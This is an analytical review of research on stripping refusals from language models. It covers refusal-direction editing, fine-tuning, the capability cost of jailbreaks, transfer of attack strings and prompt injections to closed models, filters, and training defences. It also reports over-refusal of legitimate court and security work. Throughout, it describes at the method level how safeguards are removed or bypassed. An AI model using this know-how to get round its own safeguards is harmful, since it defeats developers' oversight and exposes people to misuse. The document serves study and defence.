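In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) edited a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to reduce its refusals in work for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Court staff use open-weight models on the court's own machines to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and some models refuse to process them. After the edit, refusals on the court's tasks fell from 6.8 per cent to zero, and translation quality dropped by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

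The edited model kept nearly all of its measured skill on general tests. It lost 0.7 points on MMLU and 0.2 on HellaSwag, and gained 0.5 on a test of following instructions, though its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, more than for any model in the 2024 paper. The attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested a publicly available edited copy of the same model, which answered 82.5 per cent of the harmful requests.

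The edit may have improved the court's summaries. The original model softened or left out explicit details in 12.3 per cent of them, and the edited model did so in 3.7 per cent. This measure is unreliable because the AI judges often disagreed about what counted as softening, but a manual check found a difference in the same direction. Safety training can evidently reduce the quality of answers as well as their number, so removing it can make a model better at a task.

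The results are less certain for the largest models. The 2024 paper tested models only up to 72 billion parameters and the Swiss study used 70 billion, whereas leading open-weight models are many times larger. At that scale, removing refusals often leaves a worse model. Researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so size alone does not prevent it. But an almost unchanged score at 70 billion parameters is weak evidence that a trillion-parameter model would lose as little capability.

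### The jailbreak tax

Prompt attacks can reduce a model's capability far more than editing its weights does. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to measure by grading a jailbroken model's harmful answers, because grading a weapon design takes expertise, and the grader would also need to know how well the model could have answered without safety training.

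The researchers avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, attacked those refusals, and graded the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing refusals, rewording school mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs. They also reworded the problems to involve unusual but harmless subjects such as unicorns, and kept only those the model could solve in that form, which made it less likely that strange wording alone caused the errors.

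They define the jailbreak tax as the fraction of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

Accuracy under attack includes only questions the model attempted. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of a set of problems before an attack. If the attack gets it to attempt every problem but it solves only 45 per cent, the attack has a success rate of 100 per cent and a jailbreak tax of 50 per cent.

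Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks and found that the loss of accuracy varied widely, even between attacks with similar success rates. The worst reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92 per cent. Attacks that heavily rewrote the request caused especially large losses, perhaps because the model answered a different question. The best attacks restored nearly all of the original accuracy, which suggests that refusal training had left the underlying ability intact.

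More capable models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy (about 20 percentage points), while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7 per cent (about 7 points). The most advanced jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Across all the models, accuracy fell more on questions that required a lot of reasoning than on questions that mostly required recall, with average losses of 21.8 and 12 per cent on the two most contrasting tests.

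Many of these jailbreaks disguise the request, and a weak model may fail to understand it. A stronger model can decode the request and still have capacity left to answer it. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less useful. If the trend has continued, newer models lose even less capability when jailbroken.

Users of an open-weight model edited to remove refusal can make harmful requests in plain words. When jailbreaks greatly reduced a model's capability, this gave the edited model a substantial capability advantage over a jailbroken one. That advantage shrinks as jailbreaks reduce capability less, though a user of a hosted model still has to get past its filters and avoid a ban.

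### Answering and answering well

Removing refusals can help a user only with requests that the model would have refused but is able to carry out. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested how much this matters for computer security, where models sometimes refuse legitimate defensive work. They gave three small Qwen models 30 authorised security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. They then suppressed a refusal direction while the models ran.

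In this experiment, unsafe compliance rose far more than the security score. Three models each received ten misuse requests, and the number of unsafe answers rose from 3 to 14 out of 30.

Reducing refusals could raise the security score only a little, because the original models refused only 17 per cent of the security tasks. Suppressing the direction lowered this to 11 per cent, and the score rose from 0.46 to 0.50. If refused tasks scored zero, the original models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted (0.46 divided by 0.83). Attempting 89 per cent of tasks at the same standard would give about 0.49, which is very close to the measured 0.50, so the models apparently attempted slightly more tasks but did them no better.

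Suppressing a random direction reduced refusals on the security tasks by as much as suppressing the refusal direction did, but left unsafe compliance at 0.10. The small gain on legitimate work may therefore have had little to do with the refusal direction, but the increase in unsafe answers probably came from suppressing it. In an earlier pilot with fewer prompts, suppressing the refusal direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 8 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

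Fine-tuning on 240 examples of security work had a much larger effect, raising the average score to 0.87 and unsafe compliance only to 0.13. Some of the gain in score may have come from learning what kind of answer the automatic scoring rewarded. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, fine-tuning raised the number of successes from one to two. Even so, the experiment shows that further training can teach a model to do a task, while erasing a refusal direction can only release ability the model already has.

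Isaac and Gervais used models of at most 3 billion parameters, which are poor at security work to begin with. Removing refusals would raise performance much more in a stronger model that refused most security requests.

### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it complies with by its accuracy on related multiple-choice questions. The safety gap is the difference between this product for the model with refusal removed and for the original.

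The example below uses the approximate accuracies the researchers found for the smallest and largest Llama 3 models on questions related to biological weapons. The compliance rates are invented, and are the same for both models to show the effect of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, before and after removal | Effective capability, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 4% → 90% | 0.02 → 0.50 | 0.47 |
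| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 4% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.77 | 0.73 |

Before refusal is removed, the two models look almost equally safe because both refuse nearly everything. Afterwards, the larger model is considerably more dangerous than the smaller one. A developer who tests only intact models would miss this difference.

The measured results followed the same pattern. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests and had an effective capability below 0.05, whatever their size. The original Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied much more often. Stripped models complied with up to 95 per cent, and their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The gap in effective capability between original and stripped models therefore grew with model size, for Llama 3 and for Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers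 stripped the 405-billion-parameter model only by fine-tuning, because they couldn't apply the refusal edit to the compressed version they used.

Multiplying the compliance rate by multiple-choice accuracy is a reasonable shortcut, but it can mislead. The dangerous requests have no published answers, and the multiple-choice questions are harmless, so nobody checks whether a dangerous answer is correct. Suppose a model complies with half of all dangerous requests and knows enough to answer half of them. The product is 0.25, but the true share of useful answers could be anywhere from zero, if it complies only when it doesn't know the answer, to 0.5, if it complies only when it does. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* also acknowledges that the product is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

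Guessing also distorts the comparison between model sizes. With four options, a model that guesses every answer would score about 25 per cent, so its effective capability would be 0.25 if it complied with every request. Correcting for guesses reduces an accuracy of 55 per cent to 40 per cent and one of 85 per cent to 80 per cent. By this estimate, the largest Llama model has about twice the knowledge of the smallest, although its uncorrected accuracy is only about one and a half times as high. The published measure therefore probably overstates the danger of small models and understates how quickly the gap between small and large models grows.

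### What multiple-choice scores leave out

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognise a correct statement among four, but someone misusing the model needs it to produce the statement, notice what is missing from a plan and explain what to do when something fails. FAR.AI's test is even further from ordinary use, because it takes the option the model gives the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to answer. This sensibly measures knowledge separately from refusals, but it does not measure the help a person would receive.

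Small losses can also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. At 98 per cent reliability per step, it succeeds about 67 per cent of the time, and at 96 per cent, about 44 per cent. A two-point loss that would be hard to detect on a standard test could therefore remove a third of the model's successes, unless the model or its user catches the errors. Zhu and colleagues saw a hint of this in a preliminary test on a task that required a model to act over several steps. A selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent, far more than on the exam questions.

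The danger posed by a model with a given score can depend on who uses it. An expert can spot and correct a wrong answer, but already knows much of what the model could provide. A beginner has more to gain, but is less able to tell a good answer from a confident mistake. A model gives neither of them materials, equipment or practical experience, and they could have found some of its answers through a web search. Measuring the danger directly would require comparing what people achieve using a model with refusal removed, an intact model or a search engine. The studies of edited models above tested the models and did not run such trials.

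### Edited and fine-tuned models side by side

Arditi and colleagues compared their own edit of Llama 3 8B with fine-tuning the model on 243 harmful requests and answers, which took about ten minutes on one chip. The original model refused 95 per cent of harmful requests, the edited model refused 1 per cent and the fine-tuned model refused none. A classifier judged 15 per cent of the edited model's answers and 8 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to be safe, so fine-tuning was slightly more thorough.

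They also measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On text that the original model had written, the edit increased the loss from 0.195 to 0.213 and fine-tuning increased it to 0.273. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the model roughly four times as far from its original behaviour as the edit had. This does not necessarily mean it became worse, since the fine-tuned model had a lower loss than the original on a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, probably because its training examples were written in a similar style.

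The FAR.AI comparison is closer to a test of usefulness. A language model rated answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, and fine-tuned Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models. Edited models scored about the same as the originals. The loss from fine-tuning was smaller in larger models and did not appear in the multiple-choice scores. In Volkov's mathematics tests, Llama 3 70B also scored higher after editing than after fine-tuning.

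But fine-tuning can remove refusal without such losses. Yang and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues found little or no overall decline in 2023. The outcome depends on the training examples and how carefully someone uses them. The edit can also reduce capability. The 18.8-point fall in Young's tests was more than twice the largest loss in mathematics that Volkov measured after fine-tuning, although the models and test conditions differed.

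Preserved capability is therefore a modest advantage of the edit, and it matters mainly to people who would fine-tune badly. If a finding leads to a method that is easy and usually does little damage to capability, these people are more likely to get a stripped model, and that model will be better. Skilled attackers gain much less. They can fine-tune without doing much damage, train the model to be better at their intended task, or combine fine-tuning with the edit, as the maker of one commercial stripped model did.

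## Whether findings on open models carry over to closed ones

By the end of 2023, cheap fine-tuning could already remove the safety training from a downloaded model. This is the main reason to think that later methods added little risk, but it does not apply to closed models. People who use GPT-5 or Claude through an app do not have the weights, so they cannot fine-tune the model on their own machines or edit out its refusal direction. If research on open models makes closed models easier to attack, it gives attackers an ability they did not already have.

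For a closed model, the baseline is what an attacker can achieve just by sending text. That can be a lot, since FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading closed models. The best closed models are also more capable than the best open-weight ones, which raises h, the extra harm a successful misuser could do. But a developer can patch a hosted model, so an attack on it may soon stop working.

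### Three routes

Attackers cannot use weight edits such as abliteration on a closed model. Knowing which parts of one model control refusal can help an attacker weaken refusal in a related model, but only if the attacker also has that model's weights. Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, identified processing units involved in refusal in the open model Qwen2.5 and switched off the matching units in two models built from it. The share of harmful requests these models answered rose from 1.9 to 73.2 per cent in one and from 7.0 to 86.3 per cent in the other.

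Prompts carry over to closed models more easily. An attacker can develop a prompt on an open model, using the model's internals to guide the search and making unlimited attempts without risking an account ban. The finished prompt is only text, so the attacker can then send it to any chatbot. Most research on transfer measures how often such a prompt works on a model it was not made for.

Knowing how refusal works might also help, even if no particular prompt or edit carries over. For example, a near-gibberish string weakened the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, which suggests what a successful prompt has to do inside a model. The paper by Arditi and colleagues is relevant to closed models mainly in this indirect way. Attack strings that transferred to closed models had appeared almost a year earlier.

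### The first results and the first doubts

Those strings came from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which is separate from the work Andy Zou led on harmfulness directions. The team found the strings using the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to the closed models of the time.

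| Closed model | Request alone | At least one string worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column shows best-case results, counting a success if any of four strings worked, and for PaLM 2 if any of eight answers to a prompt complied. On GPT-4, three of the four strings worked for 34.5, 29.1 and 24.2 per cent of requests. If they had failed independently, trying all four should have succeeded at least 65 per cent of the time, but the actual rate was 46.9 per cent. Requests that GPT-4 refused with one string therefore tended to be refused with the others too, and an attacker could not overcome a firm refusal just by collecting more strings of the same kind.

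Zou and colleagues defended publication much as Arditi's team later would. They argued that any dedicated team would have found the technique, that people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, and that the added harm was therefore "relatively small for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as people gave AI systems more autonomy. They also told the affected companies in advance and expected some of the exact strings to stop working. Advance notice is more useful here than for open weights, because a company can change a model it hosts. But blocking known strings doesn't stop someone from generating new ones, and the team doubted that developers could ever fully fix the weakness.

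Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether attack strings transfer between models, using 13 open models and up to 24 hours of computing per string. They measured how much each string increased harmful answers compared with the same requests without it. Strings made on Zou's source models produced no increase on Gemma 7B, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 or one version of Starling. Strings made on either the 7-billion or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the other. The resistant models were all trained on human or AI preferences between answers, whereas models trained only to imitate examples of refusals were much easier to attack.

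Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They put limited weight on either result because the companies might have patched the models, and outsiders did not know what filters were used with them.

A 2024 workshop paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that such strings transfer even when made on one model for one request. Both results could hold if most strings fail on other models and a few work on many. Meade and colleagues averaged over three strings per source, which is a fair test of reliability, but an attacker can keep only the best string.

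### Why some prompts carry over

Zou's team suspected that their attacks transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested a general version of this idea on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which pairs of prompts it represented as close neighbours. They measured the similarity of two models as the number of pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. This score can range from 0 to 1, and was rarely above 0.5.

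They then tried 10,329 attack prompts on every model. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Transfer was never weak between very similar models. It was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so similarity helps a prompt carry over but isn't necessary.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Angell and colleagues trained one open model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, in three pairings across different families. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and attack prompts made on the imitator worked better on the model it had imitated. This fits Zou's suspicion about Vicuna. It is also worrying for closed models, since anyone can collect harmless answers from a chatbot without looking like an attacker, although every target in the study was an open model. The researchers also used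 the refusal direction to help make some of their attack strings, a clear case of an interpretability finding being used in a prompt attack.

However, a prompt's strength against its source model can be a poor guide to how well it transfers to other models. Zou and colleagues found that strings transferred less well when they were refined for too long. Angell's prompts were mostly stock jailbreaks, whereas a string refined against one model may come to depend on that model's quirks.

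Attacks also tend to transfer better from well-defended models to weaker ones than the other way round. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the better defended of two open models, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. A public contest in prompt injection showed the same pattern with closed models. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so it tests whether the agent obeys third parties rather than whether it refuses harmful requests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64 per cent on more vulnerable models. The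 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model.

Prompts that attackers develop on a weakly defended open model are therefore likely to fail on the best closed ones. This protection may shrink as open-weight models become better at refusing, because a model that is harder to break is better to practise on.

### Tests on newer closed models

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes an automated search for deceptive conversations that get past a model's refusals, with up to 100 attempts per request. Conversations that had worked on three other open models succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b only 2 to 24 per cent of the time, while those found on gpt-oss-120b succeeded against the other three 46 to 72 per cent of the time. The researchers then sent the 40 highest-scoring conversations, unchanged, to closed models. They got substantially harmful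 answers 90 per cent of the time from GPT-4o mini, 70 per cent from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5 per cent from Claude Opus 4.7 and 15 per cent from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The search used only the model's replies, not its internals or any interpretability finding. The open weights still helped by giving the attacker a private copy to practise on. Counting only answers with the maximum harm score lowers the rates to 27.5 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 17.5 for GPT-5, 22.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 5 to 7.5 for the two Claude models.

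In November, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *JailBound* on jailbreak prompts they had refined using Qwen2.5-14B's weights. The refined prompts worked about 21 to 36 per cent of the time on three closed models and 41 to 61 per cent on six open ones. On the open models, this was a gain of 20 to 28 percentage points over the original prompts. Without the original prompts' success rate on the closed models, we can't tell how much of the 21 to 36 per cent came from access to Qwen's weights, because the original prompts were already jailbreaks and may have worked fairly often by themselves.

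Dumitrescu and colleagues offer the best test of whether general knowledge gained from open models helps in attacking closed ones. They used what they had learned about refusal-related units in open models to guide the writing of new prompts, without querying the target. The prompts succeeded 74.3 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 83.3 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 54.7 per cent on the latter for an earlier method based on similar units. Each prompt took 20 runs of an open model. The researchers call their success rates competitive with those of methods that need far more computation, some of which require no knowledge of internals. The finding therefore seems mainly to have reduced the computation needed for transfer attacks, rather than made new ones possible.

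Two other studies found less transfer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes two white-box attacks with repeated tries. One succeeded on 9 per cent of requests to GPT-4o and 44 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other succeeded on 13 per cent for GPT-4o and 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, so neither model was consistently safer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attack strings made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An automated search aimed directly at GPT-5, using only its replies, succeeded about 5 per cent of the time.

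| Study | Used the open model's internals? | Success on closed models |
|---|---|---|
| *ContextualJailbreak*, May 2026 | No | GPT-4o mini 90%, GPT-5 70%, Gemini 3 Flash 70%, Claude Opus 4.7 17.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 15% |
| Hofer and colleagues, June 2026 (prompt injection) | Yes | GPT-5: did not transfer |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues, August 2026 | Yes | Gemini 2.0 Flash 83.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 74.3% |
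| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, September 2026 | Yes | GPT-4o 9% and 13%, Claude Sonnet 4 44% and 2% |
| Wu and colleagues, November 2026 | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2%, GPT-4.1 29.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8% |

These figures come from different requests, judges and numbers of tries, so the differences between rows mean little. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) shows how much the judging matters. It tested attacks made for one generation of Google's open Gemma models on the others. The attacks got harmful answers only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time, but two of the generations failed to refuse 44 to 52 per cent of the time. Most of those non-refusals were harmless, though an earlier version of the paper had reported non-refusals as successful transfer. A study that counts every non-refusal as a success could overstate transfer several times over.

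Nobody appears to have published a transfer test on the newest closed models, such as GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable. The closest evidence is *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), in which ready-made prompts almost never worked on either model, but attacks that adapted to the model's replies did better. A transferred prompt is also fixed in advance, so it would probably do badly unless the attacker adapted it to the model's replies.

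### Filters outside the model

Most of these attacks aim to stop a model from refusing. The filters around a hosted model, often AI classifiers, do not depend on the model refusing, so they can still work when refusal fails completely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a transferred prompt gets past a model's refusals 70 per cent of the time and that a classifier misses 5 per cent of the resulting answers. If the two fail independently, the attack succeeds 3.5 per cent of the time. A better understanding of refusal might raise the first figure to 100 per cent, but the attack would still succeed only 5 per cent of the time. Assuming independence favours the defender, because a disguise that fools the model may also fool the classifier. An attacker can also target the classifier directly, but the classifier has no refusal direction that the attacker could find by studying an open chat model.

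Anthropic describes such a system in a post about Claude Fable 5. The model has cybersecurity classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and later monitoring of use. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some harmless requests so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. The post gives no figures for how many attacks they catch. The cybersecurity classifiers also leave out some subjects, such as fraud and scams without malware, though separate classifiers may block some of these.

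Some published evidence indicates that classifiers work. Angell and colleagues, who conclude that safeguards inside the weights will remain vulnerable, recommend external ones such as constitutional classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tested these in 2025 over thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. No tester found a universal jailbreak that made an early guarded model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded one. Most of that team worked for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and has compared its Claude models with the open-weight GLM-5.3. Independent tests would carry more weight because Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that hosted models are safer.

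Fable 5 is the clearest case of a target with separate classifiers, and the red-team study attacked it directly. It is much less clear what protected the closed models in the transfer tests. Wu and colleagues mention filters, size and safety training as possible reasons for Claude's low rates, but did not try to separate their effects. *ContextualJailbreak* credits Anthropic's safety training, though a test through a public interface cannot easily distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a filter. If training explains the low rates, a better understanding of refusal might eventually help more attacks transfer, but if filters explain them, it probably would not.

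Anthropic also proposes scoring the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Like marginal risk, the score depends partly on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Getting a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. If a jailbreak does give attackers something new, its score also rises with how easily they can learn the technique. A public technique gets the highest score on that measure and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero, so publishing such a jailbreak makes it more severe by this standard.

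### Fine-tuning services and stolen weights

Fine-tuning services are a partial exception, since they change a hosted model's weights without revealing them. Zhan and colleagues used one to remove most of GPT-4's refusals in 2023. These services accept training examples but don't let users edit chosen weights, so knowing about the refusal direction doesn't directly help an attacker. Research on fine-tuning does carry over, because examples that remove an open model's refusals may also weaken a closed model's, and an open model whose refusals have been removed can write those examples. The developer can still inspect the examples, test the altered model, filter its answers and close the attacker's account.

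Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans, and can edit it like any open-weight model. The thief would have reason to expect the model to have a refusal direction, since Arditi and colleagues found one in every open model they tried.

Even so, the finding would add little to what the thief could do. A group that could break into a leading AI company and run the stolen model could almost certainly fine-tune it, so Δp, the change that publication makes to the group's chances, is close to zero. The finding would matter more if the thief leaked the weights. The model would then be open in practice, and an easier method of stripping its safeguards might make the first stripped copy appear sooner, though few people could afford to run it. Nearly all the blame for any harm would still belong to the theft and the leak.

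### How much risk this route adds

The refusal-direction paper probably adds very little risk to closed models. Its main attack does not work on them, and transferable attack strings existed before it. The paper's insight has helped researchers make such strings, but *ContextualJailbreak* reached a 70 per cent success rate on GPT-5 without using anything like that insight. An attacker without interpretability research would still have good alternatives.

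In 2023, white-box attack strings often got several of the most widely used chatbots to comply with requests they almost always refused when asked directly. The improvement over handwritten jailbreaks already in circulation was smaller. The risk from publishing similar strings now, or the code for making them, is likely to be greatest for closed models with weak refusals and no classifiers, and for subjects that classifiers do not cover. It is probably low for well-defended models, since the attacker has to get past several safeguards and the developer can respond.

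This estimate is much less certain than the one for open weights, where anyone can repeat the experiments. Transfer rates on closed models range from almost nothing to 90 per cent, and the highest are for older or smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The most useful missing experiment would compare transferred prompts with handwritten jailbreaks and with prompts made without access to any model's internals, testing each set on a current closed model with its classifiers on and off. Only the developers, or evaluators they give access to, can switch the classifiers off.

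## Whether open-weight safeguards have to be fragile

Arditi's team could defend publishing the refusal finding in 2024 because fine-tuning already removed refusals cheaply from the models of the time. Developers might yet train models whose refusals are expensive to remove, and a new attack on such a model could add a lot of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing such a model's refusals costs $50,000 and a newly published method does it for $5. Many people who could not have afforded to remove the refusals before could then do so, and the 2024 defence of publication would no longer apply.

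Some fragility is unavoidable in open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can keep training the model. But removing the safeguards now costs a few dollars, and that price may depend on how developers have trained their models so far.

### Why refusals come off so easily

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the weakness to the opening words of an answer. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, and 96.1 per cent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training will almost always complete a refusal after an opening like that. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time, but only 2.1 per cent of the time when made to begin with an apology and a refusal. For Gemma's base version, the rate fell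 from 85.4 to 1 per cent.

Safety training can therefore look successful while changing little except how answers begin. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that their predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. This also makes refusals easy to bypass. When the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer and let the chat model continue, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they supplied more of the answer.

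Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. A model trained on ratings of its own answers soon learns to open with a refusal, so raters hardly ever see a harmful beginning and can't penalise what would follow. This may also explain why fine-tuning removes safeguards so quickly. Six small updates to Llama 2's weights, using 100 harmful examples, raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent and changed the model's predictions most for the opening words of its answers.

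Developers can change this part of their training. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, in three models, suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method. The suppression lasted well into the answer, and the models became harder to attack by writing the start of their answers for them.

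Models also have the information they would need to stop partway through a harmful answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's activations separate harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is faint in the answer itself but strong when researchers insert, partway through, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A developer could build a safeguard that reads this signal while the model runs, but on a downloaded model it would be one more add-on that the user can leave out.

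Another possible explanation is that a model's safety training depends on a small share of its weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (February 2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for weights in two Llama 2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, about 3 per cent of the total, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 per cent and left general ability largely unaffected. The test counted any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a success, so some of those answers may have been useless.

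Wei and colleagues froze those weights during fine-tuning, but this protected the model only against minor changes, which suggests that the weights don't hold all of its safety training. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. An attacker with a private copy would also have no reason to keep the weights frozen. The small share of weights involved explains why people can remove refusals with little damage to the model's other abilities, but it only partly explains why fine-tuning can undo safeguards.

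The most general explanation is that the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that an attacker who fine-tunes a model is often releasing what it learned in pre-training. Stopping a refusal takes far less work than teaching a model chemistry. This would explain why such different attack methods all succeed, and it suggests a limit to better refusal training. Developers can make refusals deeper and spread them across more of the weights, but an attacker who finds any way past them still gets a model with the dangerous knowledge.

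### One refusal direction or several

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that the mechanism of refusal involves more than the single direction that Arditi and colleagues described as both necessary and sufficient for it in each model they tested. If that direction were the whole mechanism, a developer would know exactly what to protect.

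Instead of comparing average activations, Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for directions that control refusal, and in every model they tested they found whole regions of them. They call such a region a cone. If b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. Every direction in the cone should make the model refuse when someone adds it and comply when someone erases it. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions, though in all sizes of the Qwen model, more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose.

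The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Even when two directions were at right angles, erasing one weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the other equally strong in every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test, although each new one was generally less effective than those before it. Erasing several together from a small Gemma model stopped more refusals than erasing one, which is good evidence that they act on different mechanisms. But the search used the same target answers each time, and may have missed other mechanisms.

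Other results support the simpler account, at least for practical purposes. Joad and colleagues found that typical pairs of their eleven directions had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, even though amplifying any of them has much the same effect. When they broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a core that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features tied to particular styles. They concluded that the directions affect how a model refuses much more than whether it does.

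*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar mixture. Activations for refusals of harmful requests vary mainly along one component, while those for mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more components. In his review of the dispute, Young concludes that even if refusal has many dimensions, an attacker may need to remove only one. A model can have several refusal mechanisms and still depend heavily on one.

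If many directions control refusal, the weakness was broader than the 2024 paper described, and someone using another method would probably have found a version of it. That strengthens the claim that the weakness already existed, but weakens the claim that the paper revealed how refusal works. Arditi and colleagues found one reliable way to switch refusal off, and other researchers are still working out the rest of the mechanism.

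The dispute matters more for defence, because a developer who protects only the published direction may leave others exposed. Young warns that this could create a false sense of security. The dispute also affects how risky the later papers are. When Wollschläger and colleagues published, erasing one direction already worked on most models, so knowing about more directions helped attackers little. Their paper would be more useful to attackers if developers had managed to protect the main direction.

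### Training a model to resist removal

Several teams have tried to harden refusals by simulating an attack during training and rewarding the model for refusing anyway. Young collects some encouraging results. On Llama 3 8B, one such defence cut the success rate of an attack on the refusal direction from 53 to 10 per cent. Another defence trains the model to spread its refusal over more of the answer. Abliteration reduced refusals by at most 10 per cent in models trained this way, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary models. A third defence, which plants a false direction for the attacker to find, cut attack success from 88.7 to 18 per cent.

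These results depend on the attack, and a defence may work much less well against one its designers did not have in mind. Russinovich (2026) notes in *Fool's Gold* that an attacker who adapts to the false-direction defence can raise the success rate back up to 65 per cent.

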